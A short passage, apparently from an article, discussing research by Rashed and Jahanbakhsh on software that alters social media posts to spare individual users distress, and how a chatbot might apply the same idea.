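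Authors may object to strangers seeing an altered version of their words, even if it is labeled. Still, altering posts does less damage than rewriting training data, because the original remains available to users but not to a trained model.

The same idea could work in a chatbot, which might recommend restaurants to the recovering man without describing the food. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh tested only social media, and they expect platforms to remain responsible for hate speech and targeted harassment. Such software, like a personalised guardrail, can spare its user distress but doesn't protect other people harmed by a post.
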